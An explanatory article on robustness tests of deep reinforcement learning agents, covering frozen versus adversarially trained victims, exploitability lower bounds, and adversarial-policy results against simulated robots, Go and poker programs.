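# Frozen and adversarially trained victim agents in robustness tests of deep reinforcement learning

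## What a victim agent is and how a robustness test works

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards that depend on how well its actions serve the task, and training changes its behaviour so that it collects more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Such agents play Go and video games and control simulated robots, often very well. To test how well an agent withstands deliberate attack, researchers train a second agent to make it fail. They call the agent under attack the victim. In nearly all of these tests, the victim's network stays fixed while the attacker learns, and in many of them the victim had not encountered an attacker before. Both conditions affect what researchers can conclude from a successful attack.

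### Policies, games and self-play

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, write it as π(a | s), the probability that the agent picks action a when the environment is in state s. The agent is trained to maximize its expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. It rarely sees the whole state, so it has to choose actions based on observations, such as a robot's joint sensor readings or the pixels on an Atari screen.

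In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to improve the results. Anyone who has the trained weights can run the agent, copy it or train it further. Freezing an agent means keeping its weights fixed. A frozen agent may still act differently from one game to the next, because many policies choose actions at random according to probabilities that the network outputs.

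Much of this research uses two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. Examples include Go and a penalty shootout between two simulated robots. The usual measure of success is the win rate, the share of games that one player wins against another. An agent has a separate win rate for each opponent.

Game-playing agents often become strong through self-play, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define as interaction with copies or past versions of oneself. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, each agent periodically freezes its policy while the other adapts to it, and then they swap roles. Freezing is therefore also used in training, but in an attack on a frozen victim, the victim never gets a turn to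 adapt.

An agent's average-case performance is how well it does against the opponents and conditions it ordinarily meets, while its worst-case performance is how well it does against the opponent it does worst against. An agent that beats ninety-nine opponents out of a hundred might still lose every game to the last one, and a tournament without that opponent would not reveal the weakness. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, recommends testing safety-critical policies by attacking them, since people would struggle to find the worst case by hand.

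In a game as complicated as Go, optimal play is out of reach, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, so every Go program must have weaknesses. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) therefore use three definitions of robustness that demand less than perfect worst-case play. An agent is human-robust if no opponent can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would avoid. It has high training-compute robustness if training an adversary to beat it takes a lot of computation. The third definition, which they call more speculative, is inference-compute robustness, meaning that the agent can efficiently overcome its weaknesses by computing for longer during play. The training-compute definition lets us compare victims by how much computation it takes to train an adversary that beats them, even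 when they all eventually lose.

### The test, step by step

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) set out the test for simulated robots in *Adversarial Policies*, and the two teams working on Go later adopted its main assumptions.

A robustness test begins with the choice of a victim agent. Gleave and colleagues used robots that a group at OpenAI had trained by self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps, and whose weights the group had published. In one of the games, You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. What counts as the victim depends on its network, any search it does before moving, and the rules in force, which determine who has won. A Go program searches ahead before each move, and it plays more strongly the more positions, called visits, it examines. The same weights with 1 visit per move and with 4,096 visits per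 move are two different victims, so a result for one needs checking on the other.

Next the researchers freeze the victim, so its weights stay the same while the adversary trains and during the evaluation games. Gleave and colleagues defend this as realistic because in safety-critical work it is standard practice to validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Freezing also simplifies the attacker's problem, because the victim becomes part of the environment until its owner updates it. *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (2018) also assumes a fixed victim. It acknowledges that the attacker must retrain after any update, but notes that in practice victims are not updated continually.

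The researchers also have to decide how much the attacker may know. In Gleave and colleagues' usage, an adversary with black-box access sees only the victim's actions. The Go teams grant gray-box access, which lets the attacker query the victim's network on any input without seeing the weights. White-box access includes the weights. A victim that withstands a black-box attack may well lose to an attacker who knows more.

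The adversary then trains by playing the victim repeatedly, while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the adversary's weights to make it win more often. In the robot experiments, the adversary received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. This reward did not require good play in the ordinary sense. The adversary trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as the victims, which took around eight hours on four processor cores. For Go, Wang and colleagues call the procedure victim-play. It resembles self-play, except that the adversary plays against the frozen victim and learns only from its own moves, because the aim is to exploit the victim, not imitate it.

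After training, Gleave and colleagues had each pair of agents play 1,000 games. With that many games, luck in play shifts the win rate by at most about three percentage points in either direction. The results also depend on luck in training. Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries per victim from different random seeds and tabulated the win rates of the best one. This is the right choice for finding a weakness, but judging how reliably the attack method works requires the spread across all five, which their training curves show.

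The adversary's win rate also needs a baseline, so the same victims played their normal self-play opponents, an agent that moves at random, and a lifeless agent that exerts no force. If a victim lost as often to the lifeless agent as to the adversary, training the adversary would have revealed no special weakness. In Go, an attacker with enough computers could also win by simply training a stronger player. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues track the adversary's training and playing time alongside its wins. They also check whether the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some baseline player, and the baseline player beats the adversary. This pattern suggests that the adversary has found a specific weakness in the victim's play and is not a strong player in general.

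In the last step, the researchers use the win rate to make a claim about robustness. This step depends more than any other on which victim they chose at the start.

### Playing against the victim and altering what it sees

So far the attacker has been a player who makes legal moves in a shared game. The terms "adversary" and "adversarial policy" refer to this kind of attacker. An attacker can also tamper with the victim's observations instead of playing.

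Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, brought this second kind of attack from image recognition to reinforcement learning. Their victims were fully trained players of four Atari games, and the attacker could make small changes to the screen image before it reached the network. The method treats the network's preferred action as the right one. For every pixel, it calculates whether lightening or darkening it would push the network away from that action, then changes its brightness in that direction by a small fixed amount, ε. This limit on the size of the change is the attacker's budget. A different kind of budget allows large changes to a few pixels, and in Pong the resulting attack amounts to painting a fake ball below the real one.

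Other observation attacks use a trained attacker instead of a formula. *CIVA* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that plan from images, describes one called PA-AD, in which the attacker is a policy trained by reinforcement learning to make the victim's total reward as low as possible. The policy receives the victim's observation and outputs a change to it within the budget. The victim is frozen during this training, and the training loop is similar to the one for a game-playing adversary. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, lists changes to observations among the most extensively studied attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents.

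The objection to attacks that alter the victim's observations directly is that few real attackers have that access. Other drivers can influence what a self-driving car's camera records, but, as Gleave puts it, they cannot add noise to arbitrary pixels or make a building disappear. An opponent in a game also affects the victim's observations, but it does so through its actions, which *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) describes as indirect influence. An opponent is therefore limited by the rules of the game and usually judged by its win rate, while an attacker who alters observations is limited by the budget ε and usually judged by how far the victim's reward falls. A victim's resistance to one kind of attack is weak evidence of its resistance to the other.

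### Frozen victims and adversarially trained victims

Discussions of these tests often set "fixed" victims against "adversarially trained" ones, as if a victim had to be one or the other. The phrase runs together two separate questions. One is whether the victim's weights change during the attack. The other is whether the victim had met attackers in training, or positions taken from attacks. A victim without such experience is ordinarily trained, whether by self-play or on the plain task. Either answer to one question can go with either answer to the other:

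- **Frozen, ordinarily trained:** the self-play robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked with the published weights unchanged.
- **Frozen, adversarially trained:** versions of KataGo, a very strong open-source Go program, that had trained on positions from an earlier attack before Tseng and colleagues attacked them again.
- **Learning, ordinarily trained:** a radio agent that learned to pick good channels without interference and then retrains while a jammer attacks it, in Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2020), *Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*.
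- **Learning, adversarially trained:** the control agent in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), partway through training against an adversary that is itself learning to thwart it.

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, distinguish adversarial policy attacks, in which the adversary learns to exploit a pretrained victim, from adversarial training, in which the victim learns at the same time. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) gives the usual schedule for adversarial training, in which the main agent updates while the adversary is held fixed, and then the adversary updates while the main agent is held fixed. To find out whether adversarial training helped, researchers normally freeze the victim's weights once training ends and then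 attack it.

An adversarially trained victim is thus normally frozen during the test too. Tseng and colleagues train their new adversaries against frozen copies of the hardened Go networks. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) trains control agents against a group of adversaries and tests the finished agents the same way. For each policy, it holds the parameters constant while training a separate adversary to lower the reward, and it repeats this with ten random seeds.

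Victims that keep learning are much rarer in these tests, and they complicate the attack. The jammer in the radio study only listens at first, so the victim has no reason to change its behavior. Once the jammer attacks, the victim begins to adapt, and the jammer has to stop, retrain and attack again. The term "ordinarily trained" then describes the victim only as it was when the attack began, because each round of retraining gives it some experience of an attacker.

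The victim in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) is hard to classify as either frozen or adaptive. It has a set of policies prepared in advance by training against attackers who alter observations. During an attack, it shifts its choice towards the policies that have been earning the most reward. Each policy is frozen because no network weights change, but the victim as a whole adapts. An attacker who had trained against one fixed mixture of those policies could therefore face a different mixture on the next attempt. A description of a test on such a victim has to specify what stayed fixed, not just call the victim "frozen".

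### Three kinds of claim

Researchers and readers draw three kinds of claim from these tests. Each kind needs different evidence, so each experiment in the following sections has to be judged against the claim it is used to support.

The most modest claim a robustness test can support is that one victim, with its particular network, search settings and rules, has a weakness. A single adversary that reliably wins by legal moves is enough to establish this, however the victim was trained. Since every Go program has some weakness, how easily the attacker found it and how bad the victim's losing moves were are more interesting.

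Testing one victim cannot support the broader claim that a training method, such as self-play, yields weak agents, because that victim's weakness might be an accident of one training run. Huang and colleagues trained five policies from different random starting points for each combination of game and learning algorithm, and attacked up to three of the best. This allows a comparison between algorithms, at least for those games. Most Atari policies take little enough compute to train several times, but a top Go network takes so much that an attacker who wants a second victim usually has to use a later version of the same program or somebody else's program.

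The remaining claim is that a defence works. Testing it requires a victim that has the defence, so attacks on ordinarily trained victims can motivate the claim but cannot test it. The choice of attacker matters just as much. Researchers can replay the old attack by running the unchanged adversary from before the defence against the hardened victim. If the victim now wins, it has learned to handle that adversary. They can also re-attack by freezing the hardened victim and training an adversary against it, either from scratch or by continuing to train the old one. Someone who wanted to beat the defended agent would re-attack, so a defence claimed to work against attackers in general must at least withstand a re-attack.

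## What a win against a frozen victim proves

Freezing the victim turns a two-player game into a one-player decision problem, which standard reinforcement learning algorithms are built to solve. In zero-sum games, freezing also means that a high win rate for the adversary proves the victim's worst-case result is at least that bad. A low win rate doesn't prove that the victim is robust, because a different adversary might do better.

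### From two players to one

Gleave and colleagues model the contest as a two-player Markov game with a set of states S. At every step, the adversary takes an action from the set A_α and the victim takes one from A_v. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities given by a transition function T. Each player has a reward function, R_α or R_v, that depends on both actions.

Against a victim that is still learning, the adversary has no stable problem to solve. An action that works in state s today may fail tomorrow because the victim has learned a different reply. A frozen victim always draws its action from the same distribution, π_v(· | s). Gleave and colleagues can therefore fold the victim into new transition and reward functions for the adversary alone:

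T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_v)

R′_α(s, a_α, s′) = R_α(s, a_α, a_v, s′)

Here the victim's action a_v comes from π_v(· | s), so the adversary controls only a_α. For the adversary, the victim's choice is one more source of chance, like the bounce of a ball. To find the probability of reaching a particular next state s′, take each action the victim might choose, multiply its probability by the probability that it leads to s′, and add up the results. What remains is a Markov decision process, the standard one-player problem of reinforcement learning. The adversary looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

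Σ γ^t R′_α(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

where t counts the steps and γ is the discount on later rewards, 0.99 in the robot experiments. Even an adversary that knows the rules of the game perfectly does not know T_α, because T_α contains the victim's hidden policy. The adversary has to learn by playing.

The formulas assume that the victim's action depends only on the current state. Many of the robot victims had recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, so their actions depended on earlier events too. The reduction still works if the state includes the victim's memory, but the adversary's problem is harder because it cannot observe that memory.

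Games small enough to search show most clearly how much freezing one player simplifies the calculation. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) notes that in games of hidden information, such as poker, solving for both players normally takes an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts their strategies. With one player fixed throughout, a single backward pass through the tree of possible moves finds the other player's best strategy.

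### Exploitability and the lower bound

The perfect solution to the adversary's one-player problem is the best response, the strategy that scores highest against the fixed victim. Some games favour one side however well both play, so judging how weak the victim is requires comparing that score with what the adversary could get against perfect play.

Game theory defines perfect play through the Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the adversary's side the same expected score, called the value of the game and written here as v*. A victim that plays its part of an equilibrium holds every adversary to v* or less. If u(π_α, π_v) is the adversary's expected score against the victim, then

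exploitability of π_v = max over all π_α of u(π_α, π_v) − v*

*StratFormer* (2026), a study of poker agents that adapt to their opponents, uses the same definition. Published figures are not always comparable, because some papers report NashConv, the sum of both players' exploitabilities, and others report half that sum.

Now take any adversary that training happens to produce, and call it π̂. It cannot score higher than the best response, so

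u(π̂, π_v) − v* ≤ exploitability of π_v

An adversary that scores above v* therefore proves that the victim is exploitable by at least the difference. This holds whether the attacker found the adversary by luck, by a clever algorithm or by reading the victim's weights, as long as the adversary makes legal moves. An adversary that scores v* or less proves nothing about the victim, because training may have missed a much better response.

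The inequality in the proof concerns the expected score, so the measured win rate has to exceed v* by more than luck in the evaluation games could explain. The researcher also has to know v*, or at least an upper limit on it. If the players play each side equally often, v* is a 50% win rate. But in You Shall Not Pass, nobody knows what win rate a perfect blocker would have against a perfect runner.

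Gleave and colleagues get around this by comparing the adversary with the victim's normal self-play opponent. If the adversary wins more often, the victim and that opponent were not in equilibrium. This argument is sound, but it doesn't show which of the two was at fault, since the victim might have been playing perfectly against a weak opponent. That is unlikely for the robots, because some of the adversaries won without ever standing up.

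### A worked example

Rock-paper-scissors has only one state and one move per player, so the whole argument takes only a few sums. A win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The game's value, v*, is 0 because a player who chooses each move with probability 1/3 cannot be beaten on average.

Suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the frozen victim plays rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.25 and scissors with 0.25. An adversary that always plays paper wins half its games, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, so it averages 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25 a game. Always playing rock averages 0, and always playing scissors averages −0.25. Paper is the best response, and mixing in other moves would only lower the average, so the victim's exploitability is 0.25. An attacker whose training had stopped at rock would have scored 0 and found no weakness.

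The victim's owner now retrains it against paper, and it comes to play rock with probability 0.25, paper with 0.25 and scissors with 0.5.

| Adversary's move | Score against the original victim | Score against the retrained victim |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | +0.25 |
| Paper | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Scissors | −0.25 | 0 |

After retraining, the old attack of playing paper loses 0.25 a game instead of winning 0.25. But playing rock now wins 0.25 a game, so the victim's exploitability is still 0.25. The defence would look like a complete success to an owner who only replayed the old attack, while searching for a new attack on the retrained victim would reveal the weakness at once.

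A victim's exploitability also depends on how it turns its network's output into moves. Suppose a network for rock-paper-scissors gives rock a probability of 0.34 and the other two moves 0.33 each. A victim that draws its moves from these probabilities has an exploitability of 0.01. If it always plays the most probable move, it plays rock and loses every game to paper. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) measured the same effect in an agent for competitive Pokémon battles. The attacker knew the agent's strategy and chose the best reply at each decision according to a fixed evaluation. On a payoff scale from −1 to 1, the attacker gained an average of 0.117 per decision when the agent always submitted its top choice, and 0.0004 when the agent drew from its full mix of actions.

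### When exploitability can be calculated exactly

In small games, researchers can compute the best response instead of training an adversary. *NashDreamer* (2026) queries the trained network at every decision point to build a complete table of its strategy, then works backwards through the full game tree to find each player's best response. A result near zero proves that the victim is robust, because the calculation covers every possible opponent.

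Exact exploitability values also let researchers compare training methods without relying on how well somebody tuned an attacker. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released exact exploitability calculations for five large games and used them in more than 7,000 training runs. Algorithms designed around game theory did no better than generic policy gradient methods, which adjust a network towards actions that earned more reward. This conclusion about training methods is based on far more victims than any attack on Go has had.

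Researchers can compute exploitability exactly only for relatively small games. They have done so for heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 10^14 decision points. The no-limit version has about 10^160 and Go about 10^170, far too many to go through, so the only way to estimate exploitability in games of that size is to look for a strong adversary.

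*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common procedure: fix the trained policy, train an opponent against it until its results stop improving, and use that opponent's success rate as the estimate. An opponent that has stopped improving may still be far from the best response. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which studies systems with thousands of agents, calls its learned estimate a lower bound. To tighten the bound, it runs three attackers, two with different learning algorithms and one that looks a single step ahead, and keeps the highest score.

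An estimate that falls as the victim improves is therefore ambiguous. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained adversaries against successive versions of Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The adversaries earned about 1.0 per round against a version with 10,000 steps of training but only about 0.25 against much more experienced versions. Solly had certainly become harder for this kind of adversary to exploit. But its exploitability fell by the same amount only if the adversaries came equally close to the best response each time, which can't be determined from the scores alone. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) warns that an agent may appear robust only because its attackers were trained with poorly chosen settings.

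### Learning an approximate best response

The best way to test how close a learned adversary comes to the best response is to train it in games where that response is known exactly. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) did this in *Approximate Exploitability* before applying their method, ISMCTS-BR, to Go. ISMCTS-BR combines a neural network with a tree search, much as strong Go programs do, but builds the victim into the search.

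Before each move, the adversary runs many simulations. Each simulation begins by guessing what the adversary cannot see, such as the victim's cards in poker. Because the victim's policy is available, the program can calculate exactly how likely each hand is, given how the victim has played so far, and draws one accordingly. The program then simulates a line of play. On the adversary's turns, it picks moves that have looked promising or that it has rarely tried, and on the victim's turns, it uses the victim's policy to choose the move. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates the final score, and the program updates its record of the moves that led there. The adversary's actual move depends on how often the simulations tried each option. Training teaches the network to predict the results of games and to favour the moves that the search favoured.

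The method came very close to the exact answer in most of the small games. Against opponents that move at random, it earned at least 95% of the best possible score in simple card games and small versions of the board game Scotland Yard, and 90% in heads-up limit hold'em. Timbers and colleagues also tested it on policies that approximate an equilibrium but still have weaknesses, and it earned between 94.9% and 99.9% of the best possible score against them.

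An older method for poker, local best response, does worse on some of the same tests. It searches only a short way ahead and uses a hand-written rule to judge positions. Against the random player in limit hold'em, it won 5,690 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand, while ISMCTS-BR won 7,960 and the exact best response won 8,800. Its results also depend heavily on which bet sizes the attacker may use. Changing them took the attacker from a loss of 867 to a win of 46 against the same fixed no-limit policy.

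Yet local best response, the older method, did better against Slumbot, a strong no-limit poker program. It won 4,020 per hand, in the same units, against the original 2016 version when its users restricted it to passive play in the first two betting rounds. ISMCTS-BR later won 1,259 against a reconstruction of that version. If the reconstruction was faithful, the more general and usually stronger method won less than a third of what a hand-tuned search had already shown was possible. Good results on small games give some confidence in an attack method, but its failure to find a weakness in another game doesn't show that none exists.

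Timbers and colleagues also point out that one victim's weakness can be harder to find than another's even when the two are equally exploitable. In Leduc poker, a game with a six-card deck, a player that always folds has an exploitability of 1, and a rough approximation of equilibrium play has 1.01, but the adversary took longer to learn to exploit the second, more complex policy. This difference matters to an attacker with limited time, but the final score does not reflect it. Tseng and colleagues use a definition of robustness for Go, based on training compute, that is meant to capture it.

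### The AlphaZero result

For Go, Timbers and colleagues trained two victims in the style of AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi by self-play. One learned to judge positions from the final results of games, as AlphaZero did, and the other from its own estimates 25 steps later. Both victims ran 800 search simulations per move. To save computation, the adversary's search predicted the victim's moves using only the victim's network and not its search, which made the predictions imperfect. The adversary's win rate is still a valid lower bound on what the best possible adversary could achieve, because it was measured in games against the full victim.

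The adversary won roughly 20% of its games against the first victim and 40% against the second. In direct play, the first victim won only 23.25% of its games against the second, so the weaker player seemed more robust. Timbers and colleagues sensibly conclude that head-to-head strength and worst-case performance are different measures. But if the players take each colour equally often, the value of Go is a 50% win rate, so an adversary must win more than half its games to prove that a victim is exploitable, and neither attack had yet done so. Ranking the victims by these results assumes that the adversary came about equally close to the best response against both.

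The adversary did much better after Timbers and colleagues changed how it trained. They started it against AlphaZero with 1 simulation per move, then kept training it against victims with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. They report results of around 90% with this curriculum but don't specify the search setting for that figure. Wang and colleagues read the plotted results as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. On that reading, the 65% result is the one to compare with the earlier 20% and 40%, and the one that proves a weakness in a victim that uses search. The victims' training had not changed, so anyone who had stopped after the first attempt might have reported that 800 simulations were enough to protect AlphaZero.

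### Arguments for and against freezing

Exploitability is defined for a fixed policy, so freezing the victim is the natural way to measure it. Freezing also makes the test repeatable, because other researchers can attack the same weights with a better method and compare results. These advantages matter in practice because safety-critical systems are validated and then frozen, a practice that Gleave and colleagues cite.

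Wang and colleagues give a second reason, which applies even to systems that receive updates. Anyone who can run a copy of an open-source or commercial program has a frozen victim. An attacker can develop an attack by playing against the copy as often as necessary, without the owner of the original seeing any of the games. The system in use remains identical to the copy until its next update.

The argument is weaker for a system that the attacker can reach only over a network. An operator might notice and block an account that plays as many games as the robot adversaries needed, especially if it plays them strangely. Timbers and colleagues accept that limited access could make such probing unrealistic, in which case ordinary head-to-head results deserve more weight. Limited access makes the victim's weakness harder to find but doesn't remove it, and this protection lasts only until someone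 obtains a copy of the victim or finds an attack on a similar system that also works on the victim.

A victim that learns during the attack raises a more basic problem, because its policy changes from the one the adversary trained against. A best response to a fixed opponent can be very fragile when that opponent changes. *StratFormer* notes that it can become highly exploitable itself if its assumptions about the opponent are wrong. In rock-paper-scissors, the adversary that always plays paper gains an average of 0.25 points a game against the original victim, but it would lose every game if the victim switched to scissors. If the switch came after 100 games, the adversary would have gained 25 points on average and would lose them all in the next 25 games.

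However, a victim that learns is not necessarily safe. If the attacker knows that the victim will switch to scissors after 100 games of paper, the attacker can switch to rock at the same moment and win every game from then on. In principle, the one-player reduction still applies, because the victim's learning rule is fixed even though its weights change. The attacker can treat the current weights as part of the state and plan over a whole series of games. This problem is far larger, and the attacker usually cannot observe the weights, but an adversary can still exploit predictable learning. To test such a victim, researchers have to specify its learning rule and the number of games in the series, and report the score over the whole series.

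A victim can also adapt while its weights stay frozen, as the policy-switching victim of Liu and colleagues does. The poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) adapts by taking earlier hands into account, so an adversary that trains on single hands will face an opponent that plays differently in a long match.

### When the players share a task

The lower-bound argument depends on the game being zero-sum. Gleave and colleagues restricted their experiments to such games because even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a collaborative activity like driving. A driver willing to crash can ruin any other driver's journey, so the other driver's loss is not evidence of a mistake.

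Lauffer and colleagues call this behaviour self-sabotage, meaning that the adversary acts against its own interest in the game to lower the victim's reward. They illustrate it with a small cooperative game in which the victim chooses between actions A and B, and the adversary has an action E that gives −1 whatever the victim does. An adversary trained only to hurt the victim always plays E. The victim can't learn anything from this because neither A nor B improves the result.

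Their remedy is to require the adversary to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one policy that a partner might play. This rules out E. If the victim always plays A, the adversary can still play D, which is the best response to B but a bad match for A. The victim can now learn to play A and B equally often, which guarantees it an average of 0.5 against any rational partner. The requirement changes nothing in a zero-sum game, because the policy that most damages the victim is already a best response to it.

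Checking every possible partner would be impractical, so Lauffer and colleagues build the requirement into training with a method called rational policy gradient. The adversary trains only to earn as much reward as it can in a separate copy of the game, which it plays with another agent called the manipulator. The manipulator calculates how its own behaviour will change what the adversary learns, and uses this to steer the adversary towards strategies that work badly with the victim. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and pair the adversary with the frozen victim.

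In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve dishes together in a small kitchen, a victim trained by self-play scored 240 with its usual partner and 4.6 with the adversary. The cooks can move around each other in either direction as long as both use the same one. The victim had learned to rely on clockwise movement, and the adversary lowered the score by moving counterclockwise, not simply by blocking the kitchen.

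The fall from 240 to 4.6 proves that the victim depends on a convention and cannot adjust when a competent partner follows a different one. Whether this is a serious weakness depends on the partners the victim will meet. A driver trained in Britain would do badly in France without being a bad driver, but one who never noticed that everyone else was driving on the right would be a bad driver. The rationality requirement excludes pure sabotage but still allows partners that nobody may ever encounter. A cooperative game also has no v* for measuring how much of the loss a better victim could have avoided.

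A second attack by Lauffer and colleagues uses another fixed agent as a substitute for that missing benchmark. It searches for a partner with whom this agent does well but the victim does badly, so the partner cannot be to blame for the whole loss. They compared the attacks in a coin-collecting game in which the agents cannot see each other's position. The plain attack, which has no rationality requirement, reduced every victim's score to zero by collecting no coins, so its results did not distinguish good victims from bad ones. Against the rational adversary, the self-play victim scored 0.96, close to its training score of 0.98. Against the attack with the benchmark agent, it scored 0.16, while a victim trained with a related method scored 0.84.

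## Attacks on ordinarily trained simulated robots

Most research on adversarial policies follows a design that Gleave and colleagues developed on simulated robots. Their attack's success depended on the game and, in humanoid wrestling, on which of three similarly trained robots they attacked.

### The published robots

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained the victims for *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) to show that simple competitive games can produce complex physical skills, such as tackling and ducking. The robots compete in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and are either humanoids with 17 powered joints or four-legged "ants" with eight. Each robot senses its own joints and its opponent's position and joint angles.

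Gleave and colleagues attacked eleven of these robots. The victim in You Shall Not Pass was the only published runner. The victims in Kick and Defend, a penalty shootout, were three kickers. Sumo, a wrestling match on a round platform, had three humanoid victims in one version and four ants in the other.

During self-play, each robot met random old versions of its opponent. Bansal and colleagues had found that when robots always played the newest version, one side got ahead early and the other never recovered. The old versions added variety, but they all came from the same training run and earned rewards for the same behaviour. A blocker received 1,000 points for stopping the runner if it was still standing at the end, and nothing if it had fallen. A goalkeeper that made a save got a bonus of 500 for staying upright. So once the opponents could walk, the runner and the kickers mostly faced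 robots that were trying to stay on their feet.

The adversaries had no such incentive, because Gleave and colleagues rewarded them only for winning. Like the victims, the adversaries were trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how far each update can change a policy. The win rates below are for the best of five adversaries per victim.

### Results in each game

The attack worked best in You Shall Not Pass. The adversary won 86% of its games as the blocker, while the runner's normal opponent won 47%. The adversary lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The runner's training also treated this as a failure, deducting 1,000 points whenever the runner didn't cross the line, whether or not the blocker was standing.

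In Kick and Defend, the adversary also stayed on the ground and beat most of the kickers more often than a normal goalkeeper did. The evidence for a hidden weakness is less clear, because a kicker loses whenever it misses the goal, and even a goalkeeper that moved at random or not at all won between 30% and 50% of its games.

In Sumo, a humanoid wrestler that falls over loses at once, so the adversary had to find another method. It knelt in the middle of the platform and stayed there, and victim 1 fell over in 88% of its games while trying to tackle it. The same kind of attack won only 62% of games against victim 2 and 45% against victim 3, less than the best ordinary self-play opponent won. Both wrestlers have the same task, so a 62% win rate is enough to prove that victim 2 is exploitable, but an ordinary opponent had already proved this.

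The three wrestlers were trained with the same method but different random seeds. A researcher who tested only victim 1 might have concluded that self-play leaves humanoid wrestlers very vulnerable, or, with only victim 3, that the attack doesn't work. Only one runner was published for You Shall Not Pass, so the 86% result is for a victim from a single training run.

The Sumo results also depend on a rule change. Bansal and colleagues counted a match as a draw if a wrestler fell before its opponent touched it. Gleave and colleagues gave the win to the wrestler still standing, so an adversary could win without contact. Some of victim 1's falls might have been draws under the original rules. That would have lowered the adversary's win rate but made no difference to the victim, which received the same 1,000-point penalty for a draw as for a loss in training.

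The adversary had little success against the ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of what it observes. A humanoid opponent's joint positions take up 24 numbers in the victim's observation, while an ant's take up only 15. The results fit this explanation, but the comparison involves only two bodies, which differ in many other ways. For example, a four-legged robot is probably harder to topple than a two-legged one, however badly its network chooses actions.

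### Why the victims lost

Unfamiliarity alone does not explain why the runner failed against a robot lying on the floor. Random and lifeless opponents also behaved unlike any well-trained opponent, yet they won less than 1% of their games in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo. To beat those victims, the adversary had to find specific kinds of unfamiliar behaviour.

Gleave and colleagues also tested whether the adversary won by physically getting in the runner's way. They blinded the runner to its opponent by replacing the opponent's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position. A physical obstacle would trip a blinded runner at least as easily as a sighted one, but the blinded runner won 99% of its games against the adversary. This suggests that the adversary had won by influencing the runner through its observations. Seeing the opponent was ordinarily useful, since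 blinding the runner raised its losses against the normal blocker from 47% to 78% of games.

Blinding the runner is a diagnostic test rather than a defence, because Gleave and colleagues trained the adversary against the sighted runner. A new adversary trained against the blinded runner might learn to trip it.

The diagnosis doesn't hold in every game. *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with new adversaries trained by Gleave and colleagues' method. Blinding raised the runner's win rate from 48% to 97% and the kicker's from 45% to 97%. In humanoid Sumo, the victim's win rate fell from 34% to 12%, but it drew more often and so lost about as often as before. Manipulated observations explain the defeats in the two games where the adversary lies down, but they don't explain much about Sumo, where the adversary kneels and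 is hard to push over whether or not the victim can see it.

Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activations in a victim's network, the numbers it computes between its input and its output, while the victim played its normal opponent. They fitted a statistical model to these activations to estimate how typical any new set was. The adversary produced the least typical activations of any opponent. The random opponent's were only slightly more typical, yet it hardly ever won in You Shall Not Pass or Sumo. In humanoid Sumo, even normal opponents from other training runs produced activations as unusual as the random opponent's. The analysis confirms that the adversary caused unusual activations, but these alone don't predict defeat. The blinding test is better evidence of the cause, because it changes one thing and measures the effect on the win rate.

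### The same robots in later attack papers

Bansal and colleagues had put the victims' weights online, so others could test new attacks on the same agents. In 2021, Wu, Guo and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked the published runner again, along with a Pong player they had trained. Their adversary learns to predict the victim's actions and earns extra reward for changing them, especially when the victim's choice depends heavily on what the adversary does. In another paper, Guo and colleagues used all four of the contests above and added the strategy game StarCraft II. They trained the adversary to both raise its own expected reward and lower the victim's.

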